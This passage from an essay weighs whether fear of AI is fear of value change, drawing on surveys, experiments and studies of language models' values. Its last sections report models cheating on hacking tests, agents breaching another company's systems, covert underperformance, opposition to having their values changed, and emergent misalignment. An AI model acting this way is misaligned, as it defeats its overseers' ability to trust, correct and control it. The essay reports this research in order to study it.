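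This may explain why studies disagree about whether knowing more about AI makes people less afraid of it. Palm and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more knowledge or experience of AI saw fewer risks and more benefits. Those studies mostly measured knowledge of AI as a product or a technique. Learning how a program recommends films may make AI less mysterious, but reading arguments about what a very capable AI would want may make it more alarming.

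In the survey of experts, the safety researchers, who were by far the least likely to think the risks overstated, also agreed most strongly that some AIs, now or in the future, might have a welfare that we should care about. They averaged 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.29 among academics and 3.21 in industry. Most safety researchers also wanted people to build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon", rather than never. People who recoil from the idea of a machine mind would be unlikely to answer this way, so the results support Carlsmith's claim that the most worried writers are not prejudiced against AIs, although the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

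The Forecasting Research Institute studied the same disagreement by bringing together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Long discussions hardly changed either figure. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 40 percent and 30 percent.

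That result complicates Hanson's picture. The sceptics also saw a substantial chance that AI would eventually go badly, but they expected it to take much longer. Their calm therefore didn't come from welcoming whatever the distant future might bring. At least in this group, people roughly agreed about the far future but disagreed enormously about this century, so their disagreement must have been about how fast AI will become dangerous and whether people will control it in time.

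Some of the people who build AI also worry about it. Ortutay and Sanders report that in 2026 even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A general dislike of change is unlikely to be one of their motives.

### Who answers the questions

People become safety researchers partly because AI already worries them, so it is hard to generalise from the worried experts' views. In the survey of 111 experts, most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which the survey's author belonged.

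Self-selection also affects who replies to a survey, and only about one in ten of the 1,090 people invited to this one did. Suppose that 270 of those invited were seriously worried about AI and 820 were not, and that 20 percent of the worried and 7 percent of the others replied. The survey would then receive 54 answers from the worried and 57 from the others, so nearly half of the sample would be worried although only a quarter of the experts were. The survey could equally understate worry, if people who found the subject silly were keener to reply. A much larger survey by AI Impacts provides a useful check. It found that roughly 40 percent of researchers saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. It seems safe to say that serious worry is common among AI researchers, though we can't say exactly how common.

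Selection also makes it harder to say whether people who worry about AI welcome other technologies. Among the general public in 2021, they mostly did not, and the people most concerned about AI were also the most concerned about brain chips and gene editing. Experts who worry about AI probably do welcome other technologies, because nearly everyone in the field is enthusiastic about technology. But since nearly all experts share this enthusiasm, it can't explain why only some of them worry about AI. We can conclude that people can fear AI without fearing technology, but not that most people who fear AI are like this.

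### The missing question

None of these surveys measured aversion to value change alongside fear of AI, so none tests Hanson's idea directly. The closest item is the statement "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality" in the questionnaire by Coelho and colleagues. People who agree with it are afraid for their descendants, perhaps because they like them as they are, while Hanson's claim is about people who fear what their descendants will become.

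A better survey would ask the same people about AI and about kind human descendants with very different values. It should also measure how anxious they are in general, because an anxious person may give high answers to everything. To see how much this matters, take the observed correlation of 0.45 from the first example, and suppose that each of the two fears also has a correlation of 0.5 with general anxiety. The correlation that remains between people who are equally anxious is

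(0.45 - 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 - 0.5²) = 0.20 ÷ 0.75 = about 0.27

The shared variation would fall from 20 percent, before correction for reliability, to 7 percent. Most of the apparent link between fear of AI and fear of strange descendants would then come from a temperament that also makes people fear lumps and aeroplanes. Distrust of companies could similarly inflate the link between fear of AI and fear of other technologies, so the survey should measure that distrust too.

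## Experiments that change one feature at a time

A survey can correct for anxiety or distrust only if the researchers thought to measure them. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 300 of them anxious by temperament, and a computer randomly assigns half to read about human successors and half to read about AI successors. Each half should contain about 150 anxious people, and 19 times in 20 the number will be between 135 and 165. Random assignment also tends to balance the number of people who distrust companies, as well as traits that nobody has thought of. If the two texts differ only in who the successors are, and one group rates its future much worse, the type of successor is almost certainly the cause.

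These experiments show what can change people's fear, which may not be what caused it. Aspirin, for example, can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

### Losing the future

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was greater, because only the third ends human history, but he expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this question to the public. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations that might sway answers, and lowered 99 percent to 80 percent so that a recovery would seem plausible.

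The researchers first surveyed 183 Americans and found that people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). But people who were optimistic in general also thought extinction would be worse, so temperament might explain the link. In the next study, the researchers randomly assigned what 1,251 British participants read about the future, and they then repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows how many people agreed with Parfit that the step from 80 percent to 100 percent was the bigger one.

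| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

The happy version both draws attention to the distant future and states that it will be good. Comparing it with the reminder separates the two effects. In Britain the reminder added 27 points, and saying the future would be good added another 26. The separation is imperfect because the happy version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the reminder did not. The researchers also put the main question only to participants who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order. Those participants made up 78 percent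 of the British group who read the reminder and 90 percent of those who read about zebras, so the groups were less well matched than random assignment had made them.

People in this study seem to have thought first of the victims. For most of them, the fear that AI will kill everyone is therefore probably a fear for people alive now, and it would apply equally if the killers were human. Specialists who express the same fear may mean something else. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent agreed with Parfit without prompting, although only 28 of them answered that version of the question.

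The sterile version is close to Scheffler's infertile world. Most participants still thought the step from no sterility to 80 percent was bigger than the step that ended the species. The difference between this version and the standard one was not statistically significant in America.

None of the versions varied what future people would value. The happy future had no war, crime or sadness, and readers could imagine its people as much like themselves. We don't know whether the 77 percent would have fallen if those happy people had also abandoned marriage, music and privacy.

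Changing how people judge a risk doesn't always change what they would do about it. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's top priority. Half had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer about extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but it had no significant effect on how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education. A short course on weighing probabilities against stakes did not change people's priorities either. So even if an experiment found that people think AI successors would be terrible, it might not predict how those people would vote.

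### Machines with minds

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) varied two features of an AI separately. In four experiments, 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did, and the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people think AIs deserve moral concern.

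People seem to have worried more about what a machine might do by itself than about the idea of it having a mind. If they had mainly feared a machine with a mind, sentience should have frightened them more. But the experiments had no human comparison, so they can't show whether people would have found a human group that nobody controlled just as threatening.

Other experiments have found something close to a dislike of machines as such. The six experiments in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) found that people treat robots differently from humans even when the two are indistinguishable, because people assume that robots lack consciousness and a soul. In the experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants imagined future AIs that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they thought these AIs would be about as conscious as an ant. Consciousness ratings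 rose most when the AI had gradually developed out of a human and kept that person's memories.

That last result suggests that people care about ancestry as well as material. It also makes the charge of partiality harder to prove. Someone who saves a woman from a fire before saving a robot is not favouring her own kind if she sincerely believes that the robot feels nothing, though she may be factually wrong about the robot.

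*Substratism* (Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item scale for the tendency to value AIs less because they are not made of living matter. People who scored high tended to see AI as more of a threat. Scores on the scale had little or no relation to other prejudices, which counts against the idea that people who fear AI are simply hostile to outsiders. According to a summary quoted in *Word: substratism*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, participants preferred to protect one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones, and one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs, a preference that loyalty to our own species can't explain.

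*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey that asked the same questions about sentient AIs and humans living in the far future. In it, 33 percent of participants thought that at least some sentient AIs would be persons, compared with 62 percent for future humans. The figures were much closer on who should be able to bring a lawsuit, at 35 percent for AIs and 41 percent for future humans. Much of the reluctance to give AIs a right to sue may therefore be reluctance to give it to anyone so remote from us. Hanson would expect something similar for fear, but this survey asked only about legal protection.

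### Five headlines about doom

Some critics complain that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

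On a five-point scale, the stories about survival raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The stories did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, their readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

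These results are about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stories of catastrophe could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms, even if they don't change what ordinary readers worry about.

Hoes and Gilardi also found by factor analysis that beliefs about catastrophe and present harms form separate factors. A person's fear of AI is therefore at least two fears. The experiments show that a few alarming stories can slightly increase the fear of catastrophe, but not whether that fear belongs with a fear of strange descendants. The increase could occur because vivid pictures of the future frighten people, as Hanson says, or because readers take the news as evidence. To tell these apart, another group could read equally vivid headlines about human descendants with alien values. If those headlines also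 made people more afraid of AI, the fear of AI catastrophe and the fear of strange descendants would probably have a common source, because the headlines contain no information about AI.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) propose a thought experiment that changes one feature in both directions. They consider people who think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent, even by a safe method, and suggest asking them whether it would be good to make everyone less intelligent. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that our present level of intelligence is better than any level slightly above or below it. That would be quite a coincidence, so they need to give a reason for it. If they have none, we can suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

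Bostrom and Ord cite several experiments on this bias. In one, students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. If only taste had mattered, about half should have wanted to swap, but roughly 90 percent kept what they had. In another, researchers offered California electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable service, 60 percent chose to keep it and 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58 percent chose to keep their service and 6 percent chose the more reliable one.

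The test is easy to apply to the speed of value change. The grandmother thinks faster change would be bad, and she would probably have liked slower change, so she passes. Her neighbour also thinks faster change would be bad, but he is glad people now treat gay couples better and would not have wanted that change to take twice as long. He therefore has to explain why the present speed, which is very unusual in history, is about right.

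He could give one of the four answers that Bostrom and Ord consider in the case of intelligence: that evolution has already found the best level, that the change would take too much money and effort, that it would be risky, and that we have no duty to create different people even if their lives would be better. They reply to the second that people would make the transition once and benefit for ever. That reply is weaker here, because when values keep changing faster, courts and families have to adapt again every few years. But the answer about evolution is also weaker here, because today's speed of value change is too recent for us to have adapted to it. On risk, they point out that the results of a change could also be much better than anyone expects, so uncertainty is a reason for caution only if the likely losses outweigh the likely gains.

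The second version of the test, the double reversal, takes account of such costs and risks. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison in the water will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

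To test the speed of value change, we could imagine an ageing population whose opinions change at half of today's rate. The neighbour might approve of student exchanges that brought the rate back up to today's. Decades later the population is young again, and with the exchanges still running, values change faster than they do now. If he would keep the exchanges, he has accepted faster change, whereas cancelling them would at least be consistent with his attachment to today's speed.

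How closely our successors resemble us is a harder case. A woman may not want successors who are less like us than our grandchildren will be, but she may not want closer copies either, since they would repeat our mistakes. She then seems committed to thinking that the ordinary distance between generations is ideal. But she can reply that she wants successors to differ from us where we would approve on reflection and to resemble us elsewhere, whatever the overall distance. Two sets of successors could be equally distant from us while only one met that standard.

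Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Someone who wouldn't mind a bath two degrees warmer or cooler isn't biased if he refuses to get into boiling water. The change from grandchildren to AIs may be that large. If so, the reversal test is more useful against objections to a slight increase in drift than against fear of a takeover.

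Researchers could also use the test in a survey, but they would have to ask the same people about both faster and slower change. If half the public wanted faster change and half wanted slower, half would oppose each proposal even though nobody favoured the present speed. If 70 percent opposed faster change and 70 percent opposed slower, at least 40 percent would have to oppose both, and only they would need to explain why they prefer the present speed.

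### Four futures

The most direct experiment would combine the two features that matter most here. Each participant would read about one of four futures, chosen at random, in which the successors are either human or AI and their values are either like or unlike ours. Participants would then rate how bad that future would be, from 0 to 100. These average ratings are invented:

| Successors | Values like ours | Values unlike ours | Difference |
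|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| AI | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Changing only the values of human successors raises the rating from 20 to 45. Those 25 points measure general aversion to value change, because AI plays no part in them. Changing only who the successors are, and leaving their values like ours, raises it from 20 to 40. Those 20 points measure dislike of AI as such. If the two simply added up, AI successors with unlike values would score 20 + 25 + 20 = 65. They score 80, and the extra 15 points mean that people mind different values more when AIs hold them:

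(80 - 40) - (45 - 20) = 40 - 25 = 15

Statisticians call this an interaction. AI-specific fear is what remains after subtracting the fear people would have of human descendants whose values had changed just as much. Here it is 80 - 45 = 35 points, the sum of the 20 points and the 15.

On these figures, Hanson and his critics would each be partly right. If Hanson were entirely right about what people fear, AI and human successors with the same values would get the same ratings. Carlsmith describes a kind of person who worries about AI but has nothing against machines. Such a person might give ratings of 20, 45, 20 and 80, which would show no dislike of AI as such but an interaction of 35.

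The 15-point result is the least secure of the three because it assumes that each point on the scale stands for the same amount of badness. If people think in proportions instead, divergent values make the human future 2.25 times as bad (45 ÷ 20) but the AI future only twice as bad (80 ÷ 40), and the special objection to divergence in AI disappears. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about gambles, such as what risk of human extinction a participant would accept to prevent each future, because probabilities have the same meaning all along the scale.

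Detecting an interaction also takes many more people. Suppose ratings within each group typically differ from the average by 30 points (the standard deviation). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the 25-point difference, researchers would need about 23 people in each of the two human groups. For the same chance of detecting the 15-point interaction, they would need about 125 in each of the four groups, or 500 in all.

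### What readers add to the story

The main flaw in this design is that readers fill in what the text leaves out. "The successors are human" may suggest children inheriting from their parents, while "the successors are AI" may suggest machines killing people. The 20 points would then include fear of violence, which people would feel about violent humans too. "Values unlike ours" could mislead in the same way if readers imagined humans who practise a strange religion and AIs that care only about making paperclips. The extra 15 points would then show only that people mind a large difference in values more than a small one.

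People do seem to fill gaps like this. When Coleman and colleagues asked participants what they had assumed about human extinction, most had pictured a catastrophe with much suffering, and they were about equally split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient also made people think it more autonomous, although sentience and autonomy are different.

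One remedy is to write further versions of all four texts that state the missing facts. A new version could say that the change of power was peaceful, and that everyone alive at the time kept their home and died of old age. Suppose the ratings then fell to 18 and 42 for human successors and to 25 and 60 for AIs. General aversion would hardly change, at 24 points, but dislike of AI as such would fall from 20 points to 7, and the interaction from 15 to 11. Most of the apparent dislike of AI as such would have been fear of violence. Another version could make the human successors violent, to see whether they then seem as bad as the AIs in the original text.

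Researchers should describe the values of the AI and human successors in the same words, for instance that they care nothing for family or music and devote their lives to finding prime numbers. They could first ask a separate group how different from themselves the successors seem, then revise the descriptions until the AIs and the humans seem equally strange. The descriptions should also state whether the successors are conscious, because people disagree widely about whether an AI could feel anything. A third kind of successor, humans who gradually become digital, would help show whether people object to the silicon or to the lack of human ancestors.

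Some participants won't believe what a scenario tells them. Many participants in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* gave even the most human-like AIs very low ratings for consciousness, though others gave very high ones. Participants may also doubt a sentence saying that power changed hands peacefully. Researchers should therefore ask afterwards how much violence and suffering each participant imagined. But they can't just drop everyone who imagined a war, because more of those people would probably come from the AI groups, and the remaining groups would no longer be alike. It might work better to make the peace easier to believe, perhaps by having a historian in the year 2300 describe the previous two centuries as peaceful.

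The original short texts would still be worth using because they measure the fear people have now. Someone who reads "AI" and expects violence may have good reasons to, and a version that rules out violence removes that part of her fear along with any prejudice. The longer texts can help show how much of people's fear depends on what they expect AIs to do.

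## How far apart are the values of generations and of AI systems?

People who fear AI successors more than human ones usually assume that an AI's values would differ from ours much more than our grandchildren's will. Hanson expects the two differences to be more alike, because he thinks that human values drift a long way and that AIs inherit many of our concerns. Social scientists have measured changes in human values for over forty years, and AI researchers have recently begun asking machines similar questions.

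### Forty years of change

The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries. Interviewers ask people how justifiable various actions are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts an answer of 8 or more as "justifiable" and gives these figures for Britain:

| Action | Share who thought it justifiable in 1981 | In 2022 |
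|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 12% | 66% |
| Divorce | 18% | 64% |
| Abortion | 14% | 48% |
| Euthanasia | 20% | 47% |
| Suicide | 6% | 19% |
| Avoiding a fare on public transport | 2% | about 3% |
| Cheating on taxes | 7% | 1% |

In its views on homosexuality, Britain in 1981 falls between present-day Russia, at 7 percent, and the present-day Philippines, at 19 percent. Britain today is close to Canada and Germany. The change also sped up. The British figure was 33 percent in 2009 and doubled in the next 13 years.

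Many people changed their minds as they got older. In Britain's pre-war generation, born before the end of the Second World War, acceptance of homosexuality rose 37 points, from 7 percent in 1981 to 44 percent in 2022. Some of the rise may be due to deaths, since the oldest members were probably the least accepting. In 2022 this generation was only 19 points behind the baby boomers, so a grandmother's views could be closer to her daughter's than to her own in 1981. The generations are much further apart on casual sex, which 67 percent of Generation Z think justifiable, compared with 12 percent of the pre-war generation.

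Views in Britain on cheating other people have hardly changed since 1981, when almost nobody thought bribery or fare-dodging justifiable. Not all views have become more permissive. British views on extramarital affairs have not softened since 1989, according to *How British moral attitudes have changed in the last 30 years*, from the Policy Institute at King's College London. In Spain, the share of people who think the death penalty justifiable rose from 8 to 17 percent between 2008 and 2017.

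In Britain, 56 percent of people aged 18 to 24 think fare-dodging is at least possibly justifiable, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over. If each generation had kept the views of its youth, we would expect outright approval to have grown since 1981, but it has not. People probably become stricter as they age, so this gap may be a poor guide to how values will change.

### Differences between countries

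The differences between countries are even larger than the change in Britain. In the latest round of the survey, 2 percent of Nigerians and 81 percent of Swedes thought homosexuality was justifiable. Some of these gaps are also growing. Hanson's *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of 40 survey questions in 76 countries, which found that national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. They diverged most on questions about individual freedom and obedience, such as whether homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable and whether children should learn to obey.

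Australia and Pakistan, for example, had access to much of the same technology, but their views on obedience moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent in the country's first survey to 18 percent in its most recent one, while the share of Pakistanis who did so rose from 32 to 49 percent.

This supports Hanson's premise that culture can take human values in many directions. It is also some evidence against the view that humans will eventually agree, although survey answers are not the same as views reached through careful reflection. But values have become more alike within regions, and the divergence between countries seems to have slowed, so the figures aren't evidence that every society's values will diverge without limit.

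### Deeper values

Opinions about divorce may change faster than the values behind them. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* describes values as abstract ideals, such as freedom or caring for others, that guide people's attitudes but change less easily. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* used 11 years of data on such ideals and found few differences between people born at different times. The exception was that people born before the 1960s, in hard economic times, cared less about pleasure. The data gave little support to political scientists' theory that growing up in prosperity makes people focus more on themselves and less on others.

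Grace told Hanson that most of what changed in history was means and that core values stayed the same. The Dutch results seem to support her, though they cover only one rich country over a short period. They also show how much the answer depends on how general the survey questions are. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could both sincerely say that caring for others mattered a great deal to them, and a survey of abstract ideals would record them as agreeing.

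Research on moral universals has the same limitation. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues think that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping family
- loyalty to one's group
- returning favours
- bravery
- respect for superiors
- dividing things fairly
- respecting others' property

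They tested this against anthropologists' records of 60 societies. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the records almost always mentioned these behaviours and always described them as good. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* found that Russians and Westerners, men and women, and people of different ages also agreed on finer points. They all tended to judge harm as worse when it was a means to an end than when it was a side effect, and worse when it was caused by acting than by failing to act.

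*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* notes that Curry's theory leaves out disgust and ideas of purity. This may help explain the British figures. The opinions that changed most were largely about sex, marriage and death, while those that barely changed were about cheating, which is a failure to cooperate. If this pattern holds more widely, there may be a limit to human value drift of the kind Garfinkel expects, with fairness and loyalty persisting while sexual morals change.

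These universal values may not protect outsiders, however. A society can admire bravery and loyalty and still send brave, loyal men to burn a neighboring village. The universals are a comfort to people who worry that our successors will neglect their own children, but not much of one to those who fear being conquered.

### The same questions for machines

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 106 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They sent each model 150,000 queries and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. They scored people and models on ten basic values, including security, tradition, pleasure, power and kindness, and measured how far each model was from the average of everyone surveyed.

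| Who answered | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B, a small Chinese model | 0.41 |
| Average person | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| The rarest of five human types | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 |

Leading commercial models were an average distance of 0.98 from the middle, nearly twice as far as an average person. The smaller open models averaged 0.75. Most of the commercial models were closest to a type of person who strongly values self-direction, power and excitement, a type that makes up about a tenth of humanity. Each model's answers also varied little, so a million copies of one model would probably be less diverse than the people of a small town.

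The paper reports that most models are further from even their nearest country than any two countries are from each other. This comparison makes the models look more unusual than they are, because averaging cancels out individual differences and so puts countries close together. The largest gap between two countries was 0.48, slightly less than an average person's distance from the human average. The paper calculates these two numbers differently, so the comparison is rough. But an ordinary Swede would probably also be further from every country's average, including Sweden's, than any two countries are from each other. It is fairer to compare models with individuals. By that measure, most leading models are unusual, but some, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are not far from ordinary.

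The distance doesn't show that the models' values are bad. The most distant model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose leading values, according to the paper, are pleasure, kindness and concern for everyone's welfare. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training rewards answers people approve of and so pushes models towards an idealised extreme. Job applicants similarly give idealised answers on personality tests. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the models differ from people partly because they describe the sort of person we would like to be.

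People and models also answered under somewhat different conditions. The models answered in 625 invented situations that varied factors such as economic hardship and social pressure, while people answered an ordinary survey. Pressure changed the models' scores for power, pleasure and excitement most. Their scores for kindness and concern for everyone's welfare barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring.

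On another questionnaire, models' answers fell well within the human range. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a comparison of ten models with 20 countries, in which the models took a moderate middle position and were closest to the United States. The paper also warns that such studies usually treat each question separately. People's opinions are correlated, so someone who accepts divorce is more likely to accept abortion. A model could match a country's average answer to every question without combining opinions the way people there do.

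### How much the wording matters

A small change in a question can change what a model seems to value. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. An earlier study found that OpenAI's models differed in how often they gave the utilitarian answer, which is to save the five. Its prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", which invites a model to answer like a cautious adviser. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) removed that question and other distractions, and all four models it tested then gave the utilitarian answer almost every time, so the differences had come from the prompt. The paper cites research in which formatting alone changed models' results by up to 76 percentage points.

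The wording of a question affects people's answers too, which is why pollsters argue about it. But even when a person gives a pollster a muddled answer, her friends can tell what she cares about from how she lives, whereas researchers often have only a model's answers as evidence of its values.

*The Culture Within* (2026) measured how close together models represent different countries internally, and compared this with how close those countries are in the World Values Survey. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, depending on the model and the part of the model examined. Geographic distance between countries correlates with the survey at only 0.25. So models have learned a good deal about which cultures resemble each other. But this shows only that they know about human values, and Hanson's claim that AIs inherit our concerns requires them to share those values as well.

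### Preferences inferred from choices

A different method is to give a model thousands of choices and work out what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, over and over with different pairs. They then gave each event a score and a variance (a measure of how much the model wavers about it) that best fitted the choices:

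chance of preferring A to B = Φ((score of A - score of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B))

Here Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A scores one point more than B and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 percent of the time.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, whereas no set of scores would predict random choices well. The largest models hardly ever had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, probably because developers train them on much of the same text.

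Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More comfortingly, more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to having their values changed. The grandmother would oppose changes to her values too, though this sounds sinister in a machine.

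Mazeika and colleagues did not ask people to choose among the 500 events, so we can't tell how far the models' preferences are from human ones. They compared the models' politics with those of American politicians, but had another language model play the politicians. Some people might also produce strange exchange rates between nationalities if they had to make thousands of such choices.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with different tasks. They told five models that they were making the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave them no task. The broad order of preferences stayed almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the exchange rates varied more. For a typical pair of events, the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest.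 When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

Models reliably prefer saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt, as nearly all people would. Claims about how many American lives a model would trade for one Japanese life are much less reliable. This fits Hanson's view fairly well, because the models' most stable preferences look the most human. His critics can reply that a powerful AI would have to make the kind of fine trade-offs on which the models are unstable.

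### Preferences that do not motivate

A preference matters more if it changes what someone does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first worked out which outcomes seven models preferred. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges compared the work without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

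Models did not do detectably better work when it was for an outcome they ranked highly. That work won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, where chance would give 50. The models could have done better, because when the researchers told them how important it was to do well, their work won 77 percent of the time.

However, when winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models wrote worse than when there was no sponsor, and their work won only about 40 percent of comparisons. A general aversion to harm apparently affected their work, even though each model's peculiar preferences did not. People who worry about misaligned AI may welcome this aversion but be uneasy about how it appeared, because a model that quietly does worse work is not being open with its user.

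### Misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models given a little training in writing insecure computer code then misbehaved on tasks unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training a model on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 41 percent, and it also became less honest.

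This looks very unlike human behaviour. A financial adviser whose firm teaches him to recommend bad investments may become a worse person, but he doesn't usually start giving harmful advice about everything else. Yet the behaviour may come from something familiar, a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that seems to correspond to one. When the researchers blocked this pattern during the narrow training, broad misbehaviour fell from 28 percent of answers to none. Adding the pattern to a model that had received no bad training made that model misbehave too.

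The narrow training seems to have brought out a bad character that the model already contained. Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many villains and swindlers. If the bad character comes from this writing, Hanson is right that AIs inherit from us, but they inherit our vices as well as our laughter and law.

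*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. It also cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment depends heavily on who grades the answers and what threshold they use. Some answers counted as misaligned may come from a model that the training has only made less competent.

### Cheating and other incidents

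Models also misbehave without deliberate bad training. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill. It counted going outside the task's limits or breaking its rules as cheating, and no instruction encouraged either. All five leading models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

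The systems may have cheated more than the tests found. An automated monitor, itself an AI model, read each system's reasoning and actions to flag cheating. The AI Security Institute warns that this monitor may have missed some cases, and treats its results as lower bounds.

Some misbehaviour has affected outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its agents went beyond what anyone had asked them to do. In one, agents breached parts of another company's systems during an internal test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called a different incident "an instance of misalignment" and admitted that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

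Without a reporting standard, the number of known incidents depends heavily on who is willing to disclose them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic may publish more than its rivals, so this count does not establish that its models behave worse.

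### Alien values, human faults or poor training

So far, these systems mostly seem to pursue what their developers rewarded, such as passing a test or finishing a job, but by means the developers did not want. If they had alien values, we might expect them to pursue things that nobody wants, as a paperclipper would. Their aim is similar to that of a student who copies an answer, though they may care about little else, while most students also want to keep their friends and avoid disgrace.

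Stated values are a poor guide to conduct in both AI systems and people. The news site The Decoder describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Most people will have made similar excuses. Only about 3 percent of British people think avoiding a fare is justifiable, but the share who have done it is surely higher.

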